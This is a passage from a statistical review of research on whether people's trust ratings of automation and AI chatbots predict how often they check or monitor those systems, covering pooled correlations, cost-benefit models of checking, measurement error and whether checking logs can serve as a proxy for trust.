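This pooled estimate mostly reflects one inconclusive experiment, which has more than 90% of the weight. In the plain mean of −0.31, a study of only six operators counts for a third. Its correlation of −0.41 probably came from repeated runs of the plant, so it may deserve more weight than a sample of six people would. If it counts as 22 independent observations, the pooled correlation is −0.32, with an interval from −0.54 to −0.05.

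Adding Pak's study with its sign reversed, and assuming its correlation compares 60 people, also gives a pooled correlation of −0.32, with an interval of −0.49 to −0.13. Pak's study has over 60% of the weight in this estimate and is the one least certain to have measured checking, so the result may be weaker evidence of an inverse link than the narrower interval suggests.

When scored consistently, the correlations between trust and monitoring in the pooled studies are all negative, as expected, and a strong positive relationship is very unlikely. It is still unclear whether the true correlation is closer to −0.1 or −0.5. The difference matters a lot in practice, because trust would account for 1% of the variance in monitoring in the first case and 25% in the second.

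Pooling more participants does not necessarily give a more useful average. The two chatbot studies from 2026 had far more participants than all the monitoring studies combined. Pyae's survey found a correlation of −0.12 after screening, and the web pages logged by Yazan and colleagues imply roughly −0.45. Pooling these two correlations also gives −0.32, but they differ by more than three standard errors, so the average doesn't describe either study.

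### Is checking a better guide to trust than dependence?

Patton suggests that monitoring "may be the best behavioral measure of trust" because trust explains about 10% of the variance in monitoring (the square of the −0.31 correlation) but only about 2% of the variance in dependence. Monitoring is also practical because researchers can record it without pausing the task for a questionnaire.

These data cannot show that monitoring tracks self-reported trust better than dependence does. The average correlation for dependence, −0.15, falls well within the interval for the pooled monitoring correlation, −0.55 to +0.05. Even if the dependence average were known exactly, it would take about 275 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a monitoring correlation of −0.31 from one of −0.15.

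The comparison also involves different experiments. Trust might correlate more strongly with glances because glances are a better measure, or because a driver with a touchscreen task has more freedom to look away than a baggage screener has to ignore an alarm. A fair test would record both behaviours in the same people. Muir and Moray did this, and their results don't show that monitoring tracks trust more closely than use does. Trust correlated with use at +0.71 in one case and −0.16 in the other, one much stronger and one much weaker than the −0.41 for monitoring.

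Still, the idea is plausible. People may depend on a system because they have no practical alternative or because their instructions require it, and their use then reveals little about their trust. Patton gives the example of an operator under high workload who has to depend on a system she distrusts. She might well monitor it more, to the detriment of her other work. Her checking, unlike her dependence, would then reflect her trust, but none of the four monitoring correlations comes from an experiment that set up this situation.

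### Correlations that went unreported

The pool is small partly because researchers often measure both trust and behaviour without reporting how they correlate. Patton had to leave out many papers because they lacked summary statistics, and she asks researchers to publish these correlations even when their paper is about something else.

Missing correlations matter more when they aren't missing at random, and researchers have more reason to report a correlation when it is significant. Patton gives the example of a 2019 paper by Wiczorek and Meyer, which reports a significant correlation between trust and reliance (+0.31) but gives no figure for the non-significant correlation between trust and compliance. If that correlation were zero, adding it would lower the average for dependence by less than 0.01, because the average already includes 25 others. A missing correlation could change the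 monitoring average much more.

At least two of the experiments described earlier, Manzey's with 88 students and Petersen's with 30 drivers, could have contributed to the monitoring average if their papers had reported the correlation between trust and checking across people. Together they tested 118 people, almost three times as many as the 41 in the average, so their results would carry more weight than those already pooled. The pooled estimate of −0.27 would weaken to −0.07 if both missing correlations were zero, and strengthen to −0.37 if both were −0.40.

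The problem has continued since the review. In *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*, Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang (2024) had 52 students use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while looking for human figures in sets of four photographs. An imperfect aid announced "danger" or "safe" for each set. To check it, students had to switch from the tracking display to the photographs, which gave an unusually clean count of checks. The researchers recorded the share of trials on which a student switched and, separately, how often a student followed the aid without looking.

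After the task, the students answered eight questions about their trust in the aid, so Hidalgo and colleagues could have correlated trust with checking in a larger sample than Hergeth's. Instead, they correlated behaviour with 28 personality scores and listed only the significant or nearly significant results. The only result listed for checking was that people who described themselves as intuitive checked slightly more (*p* = 0.056), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This is weak evidence, because with 28 scores, one or two should reach *p* < 0.05 by chance. The correlation between trust and checking would have been far more useful, whatever the result.

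### Reliability changes ratings faster than behaviour

Correlations across people show whether trusting individuals behave differently from distrustful ones. Researchers can also make the automation more reliable and measure how average trust and average behaviour change. In the dissertation, Patton found six such papers and could conclude only that trust and dependence both rose with reliability. In the published review, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

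Suppose an aid improves from 60% to 90% correct, and average trust rises by 20 points on a 100-point scale. On this finding, people would agree with the aid on only about 10 percentage points more of their decisions. Someone who inferred trust from agreement would see that it had gone up but would underestimate by how much. (A ratio like this depends on how one puts questionnaire scores and behaviour on a common scale, so the "twice" is less solid than the direction.)

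The effect of reliability is compatible with a correlation near zero across people. It could even produce part of the average correlation of +0.15, just as comparing good and bad cars could create a correlation between trust and gaze. If two equal-sized groups differ by one standard deviation in trust and half a standard deviation in dependence, combining them produces a correlation of about +0.11, even if the two are unrelated within each group. Any study in the pool that combined people with good and bad aids would have this problem.

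A more reliable aid could also raise trust and dependence separately. Patton cites one experiment that avoids this problem. Bowden and colleagues (2021) changed how reliable people believed the automation was without changing its actual reliability, and trust and dependence still changed together. This is better evidence that beliefs about a system affect behaviour than any of the correlations across people.

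There are exceptions to the pattern. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people identify colours with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Dependence followed the aid's reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ at any stage. Reliability therefore affected behaviour but apparently not reported trust, the reverse of what the pooled ratio would suggest. People may notice a change in an aid's advice from trial to trial before they revise their general opinion of it.

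None of this provides a figure for checking, because the review compares trust ratings with dependence. Its results don't show that checking also changes half as fast as trust. In the AutoCAMS experiment with an early error, trust recovered over two blocks while checking hardly changed.

### Aviation and drone experiments since the review

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 again found gaps between trust ratings and dependence, but they add nothing to the four monitoring correlations.

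In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators in a simulator with four simultaneous tasks. The aviators could hand any task to the automation on their own initiative or when a prompt suggested it. They filled in a questionnaire on their general trust in automation beforehand and the Jian scale after each of four five-minute trials.

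The two trust measures were related to each other (*p* = 0.047), but neither predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they handed over a task unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt (all *p* ≥ 0.38). The kind of task mattered much more. Aviators handed over resource management unprompted in 59 of 68 trials and system monitoring in only 24.

Ranes and colleagues see this as a gap between belief and behaviour. They may be right, but 17 participants are too few to show it. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value were about 0.63. If it were +0.15, as in the review, the study would nearly always fail to detect it. Their result also can't be added to the average, because they report *p* values but no correlations between trust and use.

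The aviators' workload ratings didn't fall when they used the automation more. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring it even when it performed well. The researchers could check this with the eye movements they recorded 200 times a second, but they did not include those data in the analysis. Correlating each aviator's glances with the four trust ratings would be a small but direct test of the link between trust and checking.

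Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) found in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* that similar losses of trust can accompany opposite changes in behaviour. Sixty-eight people monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to give false alarms. The researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, and both lowered trust by a similar amount. But people complied with alarms more when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more when it was prone to false alarms.

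That makes sense if people respond to the particular way an aid fails. Frequent false alarms give people a reason to doubt an aid's alarms but not its silence. One overall trust rating can't capture this, and averaging correlations for compliance and reliance, as the review does, could hide it. In the review's table, a 2022 study by Huegli and colleagues has correlations of −0.22 and −0.03 between trust and compliance in samples of 98 people, and +0.20 and +0.13 between trust and reliance. People might likewise check the alarms of an aid that gives false alarms and the silences of one that misses problems.

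Trust and use did fall together in a related experiment by one of the same researchers. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, had people monitor two drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, people reported less trust in the other and used it less, even though it was perfectly reliable. Muir and Moray had found that distrust did not spread to an independent component, but Jackson's result suggests that it sometimes does. If so, a person's trust in one machine, and perhaps how often she checks it, can depend on how the machine next to it performs.

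## Why is the link tight in some studies and absent in others?

The correlation between trust and checking was close to zero in Pyae's survey of chatbot users and roughly −0.45 in the page visits that Yazan and colleagues logged, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Trust probably matters most when checking is neither so easy that everybody does it nor so demanding that hardly anybody does. Measurement error, uniform samples and badly timed ratings can also hide a link that exists. These effects follow from arithmetic, but few studies report enough information to calculate their size. Experiments show that workload and instructions change how much people look at automation, sometimes without a detectable change in trust. The idea that people check out of habit is still conjecture.

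### When does a difference in trust change what people do?

The rule that checking pays when *p* × *L* > *c* assumes that a check always catches the error. Often it doesn't, so let *q* be the chance that it does. Checking then pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an undetected error costs 100 points and a check catches 80% of errors. A person who expects 5% of a system's answers to be wrong values a check at 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 points. Someone who expects 20% to be wrong values it at 16. Whether they behave differently depends on the cost of a check:

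| Cost of a check | Expects 5% errors | Expects 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Checks | Checks |
| 10 | Doesn't check | Checks |
| 20 | Doesn't check | Doesn't check |

The difference in trust is the same in every row, but checking differs only at a cost of 10. Checking is worthwhile for anyone who expects errors more often than *c* / (*qL*), which is 2.5% of the time at a cost of 2, 12.5% at 10 and 25% at 20. A study should find a strong link if its participants' expected error rates fall on both sides of this threshold, and no link if they all fall on the same side.

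The results loosely fit this pattern. Students in AutoCAMS opened over 90% of the necessary readings, and their checking hardly changed as their trust rose. People who could hover over a chatbot's citations checked about 10% of the answers, and the link with trust was very weak. The link was clearest among Yazan's participants, where a person with average trust looked up a little over half of the questions. But these studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

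People in the same study may also face different stakes (*L*) and checking costs (*c*). On a logarithmic scale, the value of a check relative to its cost is log *p* + log *q* + log *L* − log *c*. If these four terms vary equally and independently across people, expectations of error account for a quarter of the variance in this relative value, and their correlation with it is √(1/4) = 0.5. If an experimenter sets the same stakes and cost for everybody, only *p* and *q* vary, and the correlation rises to √(1/2) = 0.71. The link should therefore be weaker in surveys, where one person may ask a chatbot for story ideas and another for drug doses, than in laboratory experiments. The published correlations are too imprecise to test this.

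### Do people weigh costs and stakes?

Surveys suggest that they do. Du (2026), in *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention*, asked 432 students who used AI for learning about beliefs that correspond closely to the four terms of the rule:

| Belief | Term | Correlation with intention to verify |
|---|---|---|
| AI content may well mislead me | *p* | +0.37 |
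| Errors would have serious consequences | *L* | +0.39 |
| Checking finds errors | *q* | +0.45 |
| Checking takes too much time and effort | *c* | −0.31 |

All four beliefs correlate with intention in the expected direction. Each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, so their order of strength is uncertain. The belief most similar to low trust accounts for about 14% of the variance in intention, and the others seem to matter about as much, so a study that measures only trust would miss most of what these beliefs explain.

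Du measured whether students intended to check, not whether they did, and all the answers came from one questionnaire. Under the rule, expecting errors should matter more to students who think errors are serious. The same data could be used to test this, but Du's main model only adds the effects together, so it doesn't show that students multiply the terms. A second analysis found three combinations of beliefs that went with a strong intention to check, and no single belief was necessary. However, all three included being motivated to use AI cautiously, which is almost the same as intending to check.

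Users describe similar reasoning in their own words. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's output, and 51% said they did so selectively. One participant said they were more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have a large impact, if they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. Only the last of these reasons is clearly about distrust. If the 38% really do always check, differences in trust among them can't show up in how often they check.

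Stakes also mattered in *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people who used AI to interpret images. They checked less often when the AI read text to them than when it described a scene or located an object. But when the text was a medication label, test date or medical report, they preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools. Someone could trust the AI equally to read a shampoo bottle and a pill bottle, but check only the pill bottle.

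A user could trust an AI much less on a harder problem but have no more reason to check it, because errors may also be harder to catch. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study, the share of participants who felt able to verify the AI's answers fell from about 86% for simple problems to 68% for difficult ones. Suppose a harder problem doubles the expected error rate from 10% to 20% but halves the chance of catching an error from 80% to 40%. If each missed error loses the user 100 points, a check saves 8 points on average in both cases.

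A trust rating is also not an estimate of *p*. *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018) describes a flight simulation in which people monitored worse when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable, but trust "appeared to have little impact". People may have adjusted their monitoring to how often the automation failed without revising their opinion of it. This evidence is indirect because monitoring performance doesn't measure how often people checked.

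### The same people can give correlations with opposite signs

Suppose three people rate their trust in a chatbot from 1 to 7 and record how many of ten answers they check, once in January and once in June:

| User | Trust and checks in January | Trust and checks in June | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 3.5 and 3.5 |
| B | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 | 4.5 and 5.5 |
| C | 5 and 8 | 6 and 7 | 5.5 and 7.5 |

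Each user checks one fewer answer for each one-point rise in trust, so the within-person correlation is −1. But users with higher average trust check more on average, so the between-person correlation is +1. Pooling all six pairs gives +0.66, so a researcher might conclude that trust makes people check more.

Different stakes could explain why the link is tight when a study compares people with themselves over time but absent when it compares them with each other. Suppose C drafts contracts with the chatbot while A plans holidays. An error would do C more harm, so she checks more, and her checking has shown her that the chatbot is usually right. The stakes don't affect a comparison of C in January with C in June, because her work is the same in both months, but they do affect a comparison of C with A, however many people like them a study includes.

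In a milder case, the two tendencies could cancel out, leaving the between-person correlation close to zero even though each person checks less when their own trust rises. This could explain Pyae's result, but the survey questioned each person only once, so it can't test this explanation.

### Can measurement problems hide a link?

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to random error. Random error shrinks a correlation by a predictable amount, which psychologists call attenuation:

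observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of trust rating × reliability of checking measure).

If the true correlation is −0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for trust and 0.6 for checking, a study will find a correlation of about −0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.6) = −0.35. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* demonstrated this with real data by repeatedly taking subsets of people's results on pairs of tasks. The less reliable subsets tended to understate the correlation.

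Observing each person more times makes the measure of checking more reliable, which strengthens the expected correlation with trust. If a single yes-or-no observation of checking has a reliability of 0.2, the average of six has a reliability of 0.6 and the average of 20 has a reliability of 0.83. In the example, increasing the number of alarms per person from six to 20 would change the expected correlation from −0.35 to −0.41.

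Unreliable measures can make a moderate link look weak, but they would have to be extremely unreliable to make it disappear. Correcting Pyae's screened correlation of −0.12 for reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 gives only −0.17. For a true correlation of −0.5 to appear as −0.12, the survey's questions on trust and checking would both need a reliability of about 0.24, which means about three-quarters of the variance in the answers would be noise. In psychology, *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* reports that correcting for unreliable measures raised correlations of about 0.3 to about 0.5, and concludes that unreliability wasn't the whole explanation.

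A narrow range of trust weakens the correlation too. If a study's participants vary in trust by only a fraction *u* as much as people in general, a correlation of *r* becomes

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If the general correlation between trust and checking is −0.5, the formula gives −0.28 for a sample whose trust varies half as much. If an experimenter doubles the variation in trust, for instance by giving some drivers a car that drives badly, the formula gives −0.76. One study would report a weak link and the other a strong one, even though trust would be related to checking in the same way in both. Pyae argues that a narrow range does not explain the survey's result, because both sets of answers covered the full scale. This seems reasonable.

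A study can also find a weak link because its participants differ too little in how much they check. Suppose trust correlates at −0.5 with people's underlying tendency to check, and a study records only whether each person checked. The expected correlation is −0.40 if half of them check but only −0.20 if 97% do. As *A meta-analysis on the relationship between subjective cognitive failures* explains for laboratory tasks in general, an effect that nearly everyone shows strongly is good for comparing conditions but leaves little variation between people. A stiff penalty for missed errors, for example, may clearly increase average checking but make it harder to find out who checks more.

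### When and how researchers ask about trust

Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues write in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* that researchers have mostly treated trust as steady instead of studying how it changes. Those changes can weaken the link when a study compares one rating with a whole session of checks. Suppose trust in the first ten minutes correlates at −0.5 with checking in those minutes, and at +0.5 with trust at the end. If early trust is all that connects early checking to final trust, the two will correlate at only −0.25. A late rating can also exaggerate the link, as it may have in Yazan's experiment.

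Trust ratings can be only loosely related to behaviour, even when people give them moments after acting. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023) had 146 people decide whether tweets were offensive, with advice from a simulated AI, and rate their trust after every trial. Those who reported more trust took less time and moved the mouse more directly, but trust explained only a small part of the variance in these measures. Mouse movements aren't checks, so this is only indirect evidence about checking frequency.

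Weak links between questionnaires and behaviour are common in psychology. A meta-analysis cited in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* found that people's ratings of their own self-control correlate at only 0.10, on average, with their performance on laboratory tasks. One possible reason, which *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* cites from earlier work, is that questionnaires ask what people are usually like, while a task measures their best performance on one occasion. A similar mismatch arises when a researcher asks people how much they trust chatbots in general, then counts how often they check six answers.

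The choice of questionnaire matters as well. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs*, compared the Jian scale with a scale that Chancey and colleagues published in 2017. The Chancey scale has 13 items in three groups:

- Performance items ask whether the automation helps the user do well.
- Process items ask whether the user understands how it works.
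- Purpose items ask whether the user believes in it even without evidence that it is right.

Yamani and colleagues used ratings from 129 students in four flight-simulation experiments and found that the Jian and Chancey trust scales were only weakly related. In the Jian scale, trust and distrust were separate factors, not opposite ends of one dimension. The trust items predicted all three parts of the Chancey scale, with small to medium effects, but the distrust items predicted none of them.

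Averaging trust and reversed distrust into one score can hide a difference that may matter for checking. Suppose one operator rates both "I am confident in the system" and "I am wary of the system" at 6 out of 7, and another rates both at 4. After the wariness item is reversed, both operators average 4, but the first operator might check far more often. Yamani and colleagues compared the scales with each other and not with behaviour, so future studies would need to test whether distrust items predict checking better than trust items do.

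### Workload can reduce checking without raising trust

If trust were the main influence on checking, people who look at automation less should trust it more. Three experiments that increased workload found otherwise:

| Experiment | Looking at the automated task | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Yang (2017) | Fell | Did not change |
| Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) | Fell | Fell |
| Sato and colleagues (2022) | Fell | Fell on one scale, unclear on another |

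If trust stayed the same in Zhang and Yang's study, it can't have caused the change in monitoring. Patton nevertheless describes their result as consistent with the negative correlation between trust and monitoring.

In Karpinsky's experiment, students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in a square while an alert helped them watch four engine gauges. The alert was 70% reliable throughout. When the target became harder to control, the students gave lower ratings on the performance and process items of the Chancey scale, but not on the purpose items.

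Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, repeated the experiment with an added fuel-management task and analysed data from 34 students. Heavier load cut the share of time they spent looking at the gauges from 13% to 11%. Average trust on the performance items fell from 44.2 to 41.6 out of 60, but the Jian scale data were inconclusive about whether trust changed. Whether the study detected a fall in trust alongside the fall in monitoring therefore depended on the questionnaire.

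Sato and colleagues suggest that people who look at the gauges less see less of what the alert does and so underestimate it. Less checking would then cause less trust, the reverse of the usual explanation. However, their results fit this account poorly and were the opposite of what they had predicted. They had told half of the students to prioritize the joystick task and the others to accept doing worse on it. The students who prioritized it looked at the gauges less, but their ratings of the alert's performance averaged 42.8 under both workloads. In the other group, the ratings fell from 45.5 to 40.4 as the workload increased.

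The wording of the performance items may also have lowered the ratings. Students rated whether the aid helps "me perform well", and under the heavier load they responded to alarms more slowly and missed more real faults. Some may have rated the aid lower because they were doing worse themselves.

Checking can also increase workload. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust scanned the road more often and reported a higher workload than drivers with high trust. Studies that only correlate workload with glances could therefore find a positive relationship in one case and a negative one in another. Karpinsky and Sato avoided this problem in their experiments by changing the workload themselves.

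### Rules, duty and habit

Sato's experiment provides the most direct evidence that people's checking can change for reasons other than trust. Students instructed to put the joystick task first spent 10% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 14% for the others. The two groups' trust ratings did not clearly differ, though with 17 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

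Mandatory checks can remove the link between checking frequency and trust. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system for reviewing scientific literature that makes users stop and check its work at set points. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in its output without further checking, and 19 reported low trust. All participants had to complete the same checks, so a count of those checks would be unrelated to trust. The paper does not treat high ratings as evidence that people would skip checks, partly because participants may have thought the question was only about checks beyond the mandatory ones.

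In a review that Patton summarises, Hoff and Bashir predict that trust will guide people's use of automation less when they have little freedom to decide or can't judge how much it is helping them. This would explain why the link is weaker in some workplaces than others, but the theory is about use and may not apply to checking.

People might check out of a sense of duty even when they expect no errors. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* reports an experiment in which participants chose job applicants using an AI system. The researchers told one group that they were responsible for the decision and warned another that the system could make errors. In the first task, participants clicked on one set of detailed pages an average of 12.5 times in the control group, 14.5 times in the responsibility group and 22.1 times in the warned group.

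With about 30 people in each group, the responsibility instruction's effect on these clicks could be anything from a decrease of about 7 to an increase of about 11, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a sense of duty affects checking. The warning seems to have had a larger effect, but it gave people a reason to trust the system less, so it doesn't show that people check for reasons other than trust. Warned participants also spent about half as long as the control group on a less detailed page, so they may have shifted their checking away from that page as much as increased it.

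Professional duty doesn't seem to remove the influence of trust completely. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed clinicians about AI-written notes. Those who trusted the notes more reported checking them less completely, and those who had seen errors reported checking more completely. On average, respondents said they verified 70% of the content. The paper points out that experienced users may concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong, so the other 30% isn't necessarily a sign of complacency. The link with trust was an exploratory finding based on self-reports, so it needs confirmation from logs.

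Pyae suggests that checking is a habit for frequent chatbot users, but this is untested. If people develop the habit through practice, trust should be more closely linked to checking among beginners, who have had less time to develop it. Pyae found no link among self-rated beginners either. This is weak evidence against the habit explanation, because the survey included only about 41 beginners and most respondents used chatbots every day.

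A better test would remove the reason to check. An experimenter could have people use an aid for several sessions with a penalty for missed errors, then tell them that the penalty no longer applies. *p* × *q* × *L* would then be zero, so checking would not be worth the effort at any level of trust. People who kept checking at the same rate would probably be doing so out of habit.

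## Can checking rates stand in for trust ratings?

Many systems already log what their users open, click and look at. If those logs could serve as a proxy for trust, a designer could find out how much people trust a system without asking them. Patton suggests using them this way, because one record would then show both how people use a system and how much they trust it.

A proxy can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. This one has at least three possible uses:

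| Use | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking people by trust | A strong between-person correlation | A pooled correlation of about −0.31 |
| Following one person's trust over time | A strong within-person correlation | Changes in group averages, but apparently no published coefficient |
| Comparing the trust that two designs produce | Many pairs of designs in which people check the more trusted one less | A few comparisons, most of which don't fit |

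Checking rates currently indicate only weakly which people trust a system more, and they are misleading when used to compare people's trust in different designs. Few studies have tested whether checking rates track changes in one person's trust.

### Ranking people by trust

Suppose a researcher has checking rates for 100 users but no trust ratings. She splits the users at the median checking rate and guesses that the 50 who check less have above-median trust. If both measures follow a normal distribution and the correlation is negative, the share of users she puts on the correct side of the trust median is

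1/2 + arcsin(|*r*|) / π,

with the arcsine in radians. For the pooled correlation of −0.31, this gives 60%. She would get 50% by tossing a coin, so the checking data move about ten users in 100 to the correct half and leave 40 in the wrong one. The same formula gives the probability that, of two users picked at random, the one who checks less has the higher trust rating.

She could also try to predict each user's rating. The typical error of such a prediction shrinks by 1 − √(1 − *r*²), which is about 5% for *r* = −0.31. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 15, guessing the average for everybody gives a typical error of 15 points. Using the checking rates reduces it to 14.3. Other correlations give:

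| Correlation | Users on the correct side of the median | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 53% | 0.5% |
| −0.31 | 60% | 5% |
| −0.45 | 65% | 11% |
| −0.55 | 69% | 16% |
| −0.81 | 80% | 41% |

The −0.45 is roughly the correlation for web page visits in Yazan's chatbot experiment, and −0.55 is the strong end of the interval for the pooled monitoring studies. Placing 80% of users correctly would require a correlation of about −0.81, far stronger than any of these studies suggests.

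Checking rates are a better proxy for trust at the extremes. With a correlation of −0.31, about 71% of the users in the lowest tenth for checking would have above-median trust. A company that wanted to interview trusting users could reasonably start with that group. It shouldn't use checking rates to decide which individual operators trust a system too much and need retraining.

These figures may overstate how well checking rates track trust ratings, because checking rates often don't follow a normal distribution. In Yazan's experiment, 63 of the 199 participants never visited an ordinary web page, so page visits could not rank those 63 people against each other.

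### Following one person's trust

Trust can change from moment to moment, but researchers usually measure it by asking people at the end of a session or by pausing the task. An eye tracker or click log records continuously without interrupting the operator, which is one reason Patton favours monitoring as a behavioural measure of trust.

The −0.31 correlation, however, comes from comparing different people, and the correlation within one person over time can have the opposite sign. The evidence on change over time is mixed. In Hergeth's study, drivers monitored the car less often as their trust rose over a session. In AutoCAMS, trust fell sharply after an early error and then recovered, but checking stayed near its maximum, so a researcher who measured only checking would have missed the recovery.

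Drivers can also check the road less while reporting less trust in the automation. *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020) describes a study on real roads in which drivers did other tasks while the car kept its lane. With no other task, they kept their eyes on the road. During the tasks, especially when writing on a phone, they were so absorbed that the researchers took their gaze as a sign of trust. But the drivers reported less trust in the lane keeping as the task became more complicated. A likely explanation is that writing on a phone requires looking at it, and that drivers who couldn't watch the road felt more exposed.

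If the within-person correlation turned out to be −0.31, a user who checked less this week than last week would have gained trust in about 60% of cases. A researcher using only her data would need about 80 pairs of trust ratings and checking rates to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, which would mean interrupting her 80 times. A study could instead combine data from many people.

Ding and colleagues already have suitable data, with ten rated answers from each participant. They could estimate the within-person correlation with little extra work by subtracting each participant's averages before running their regression.

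### Comparing two designs

A company might compare checking rates to learn which of two interfaces people trust more. Large groups help because differences between individuals average out. But a new design often changes how easy or useful it is to check, and averaging over more people does not remove that effect.

| Change in design | Checking | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| Car announces stopped vehicles | Less time looking at the road, no clear change in frequency | Rose |
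| Chatbot shows the uncertainty of each reasoning step | Fell | No clear change |
| Chatbot gives five citations instead of one | Rose | No clear change |
| Chatbot gives citations instead of none | Rose from zero | Rose |

Only Petersen and colleagues' car experiment fits the expected pattern, and the car's announcements also gave drivers less need to look up. Ding and colleagues' results for citations fit the proxy worst. Answers without citations had the lowest trust ratings, but a researcher who ranked the designs by checking would conclude that people trusted those answers most, because they had no citations to check. The difference in ratings is less certain than it looks, because the test for it treated every answer as independent. Ding and colleagues had predicted that the opportunity to check would increase trust, even for people who didn't use it.

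A fall in checking can reveal little about trust, as Villavicencio and colleagues' test of an uncertainty display shows. With the display, people clicked about 43% fewer links and ran about 28% fewer searches, but it isn't clear whether their confidence in the model's answers rose or fell. Average confidence was slightly lower with the display in the main analysis, but slightly higher in an exploratory analysis in the same paper (3.52 against 3.24 out of 5). One participant who saw the display did not verify answers because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information", which is a judgement about whether a search would add anything.

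It also matters whether the trust question is about the model or the interface. In *PaperTrail*, an interface that set out the evidence for each claim lowered people's trust in the language model (*p* = 0.015) but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the model less but the interface as a whole more. Reliance isn't checking, so this experiment doesn't test the proxy directly. But a checking rate would have the same ambiguity, because someone who opens the evidence could be doubting the model or using an interface she likes.

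Checking rates should be more informative about trust when two designs differ only in a feature, such as a chatbot's tone, that doesn't change the effort or benefit of checking. This still needs testing.

### Is a flawed proxy better than a flawed questionnaire?

One argument for using checking rates is that questionnaires are also flawed. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with a trustworthy or untrustworthy AI system, either a self-driving car or a chatbot. The Jian scale reached somewhat acceptable quality only after the researchers dropped some items and scored trust and distrust separately. If the ratings are noisy, that noise partly explains why they correlate only weakly with checking.

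That is a reason to improve the questionnaire. The same study found that a newer eight-item scale by Hoffman and colleagues performed well. Scharowski and colleagues also argue that studies measuring only behaviour don't measure trust, because trust is an attitude. This seems right by definition, but behaviour could still serve as a proxy. A thermometer works as a proxy because the length of its column of liquid follows temperature very closely. A checking rate that shares about 10% of its variance with trust ratings is a much weaker proxy. Adding another signal, such as skin conductance, might help, but that too needs testing on new people.

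The bigger problem is that people can check at the same rate out of distrust, out of duty or because checking takes no effort. A low rate doesn't necessarily show trust either. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* often skipped checks on simple facts or on matters of no personal importance, and one checked when "it really has to be correct", as in a university essay. That person's checking rate could rise in a term with more essays, even if her trust stayed the same.

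Researchers nevertheless infer trust from low checking rates. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), rates of hovering over and clicking on references stayed below 25% on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Since users were also satisfied with the answers, the researchers suggest a "trust gap", in which people accept content without validating it. They may be right, but users can be satisfied with an answer without trusting it, and study participants have little to lose if an answer is wrong.

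A defender of checking rates can reply that they matter whether or not they track trust. A wrong diagnosis does harm if nobody catches it, and operators can't catch one by filling in a questionnaire. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) takes a similar view. It asked people to flag errors in a model's reasoning because flagging errors can reveal scrutiny that a trust rating misses. It also recorded whether people agreed with the model's verdict and asked whether they would trust it to make similar judgements, so it didn't need to use one measure in place of another.

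This is the best argument for recording checks, though it supports measuring them alongside trust and not in place of it. It also calls for more than a count. If a system makes *E* errors, people check a share *k* of its answers regardless of whether they are wrong, and a check catches an error with probability *q*, they catch

*E* × *k* × *q*

errors. With 50 errors, a team that checks 60% of answers and catches 40% of the errors it checks will find 12. So will a team that checks 30% and catches 80%. The first team does twice the checking for the same result.

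Checking accomplished little on the medical questions in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. The group with the uncertainty display checked less than the group without it, but the two were about equally accurate (64.6% and 65.7%). Both accepted about half of the wrong answers, as people would by guessing on a yes-or-no question. The group with the display also aimed its checks better, making about 0.34 searches per wrong answer and 0.16 per right one. A fall in checking therefore need not mean that more errors get through.

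### Can someone check and still trust?

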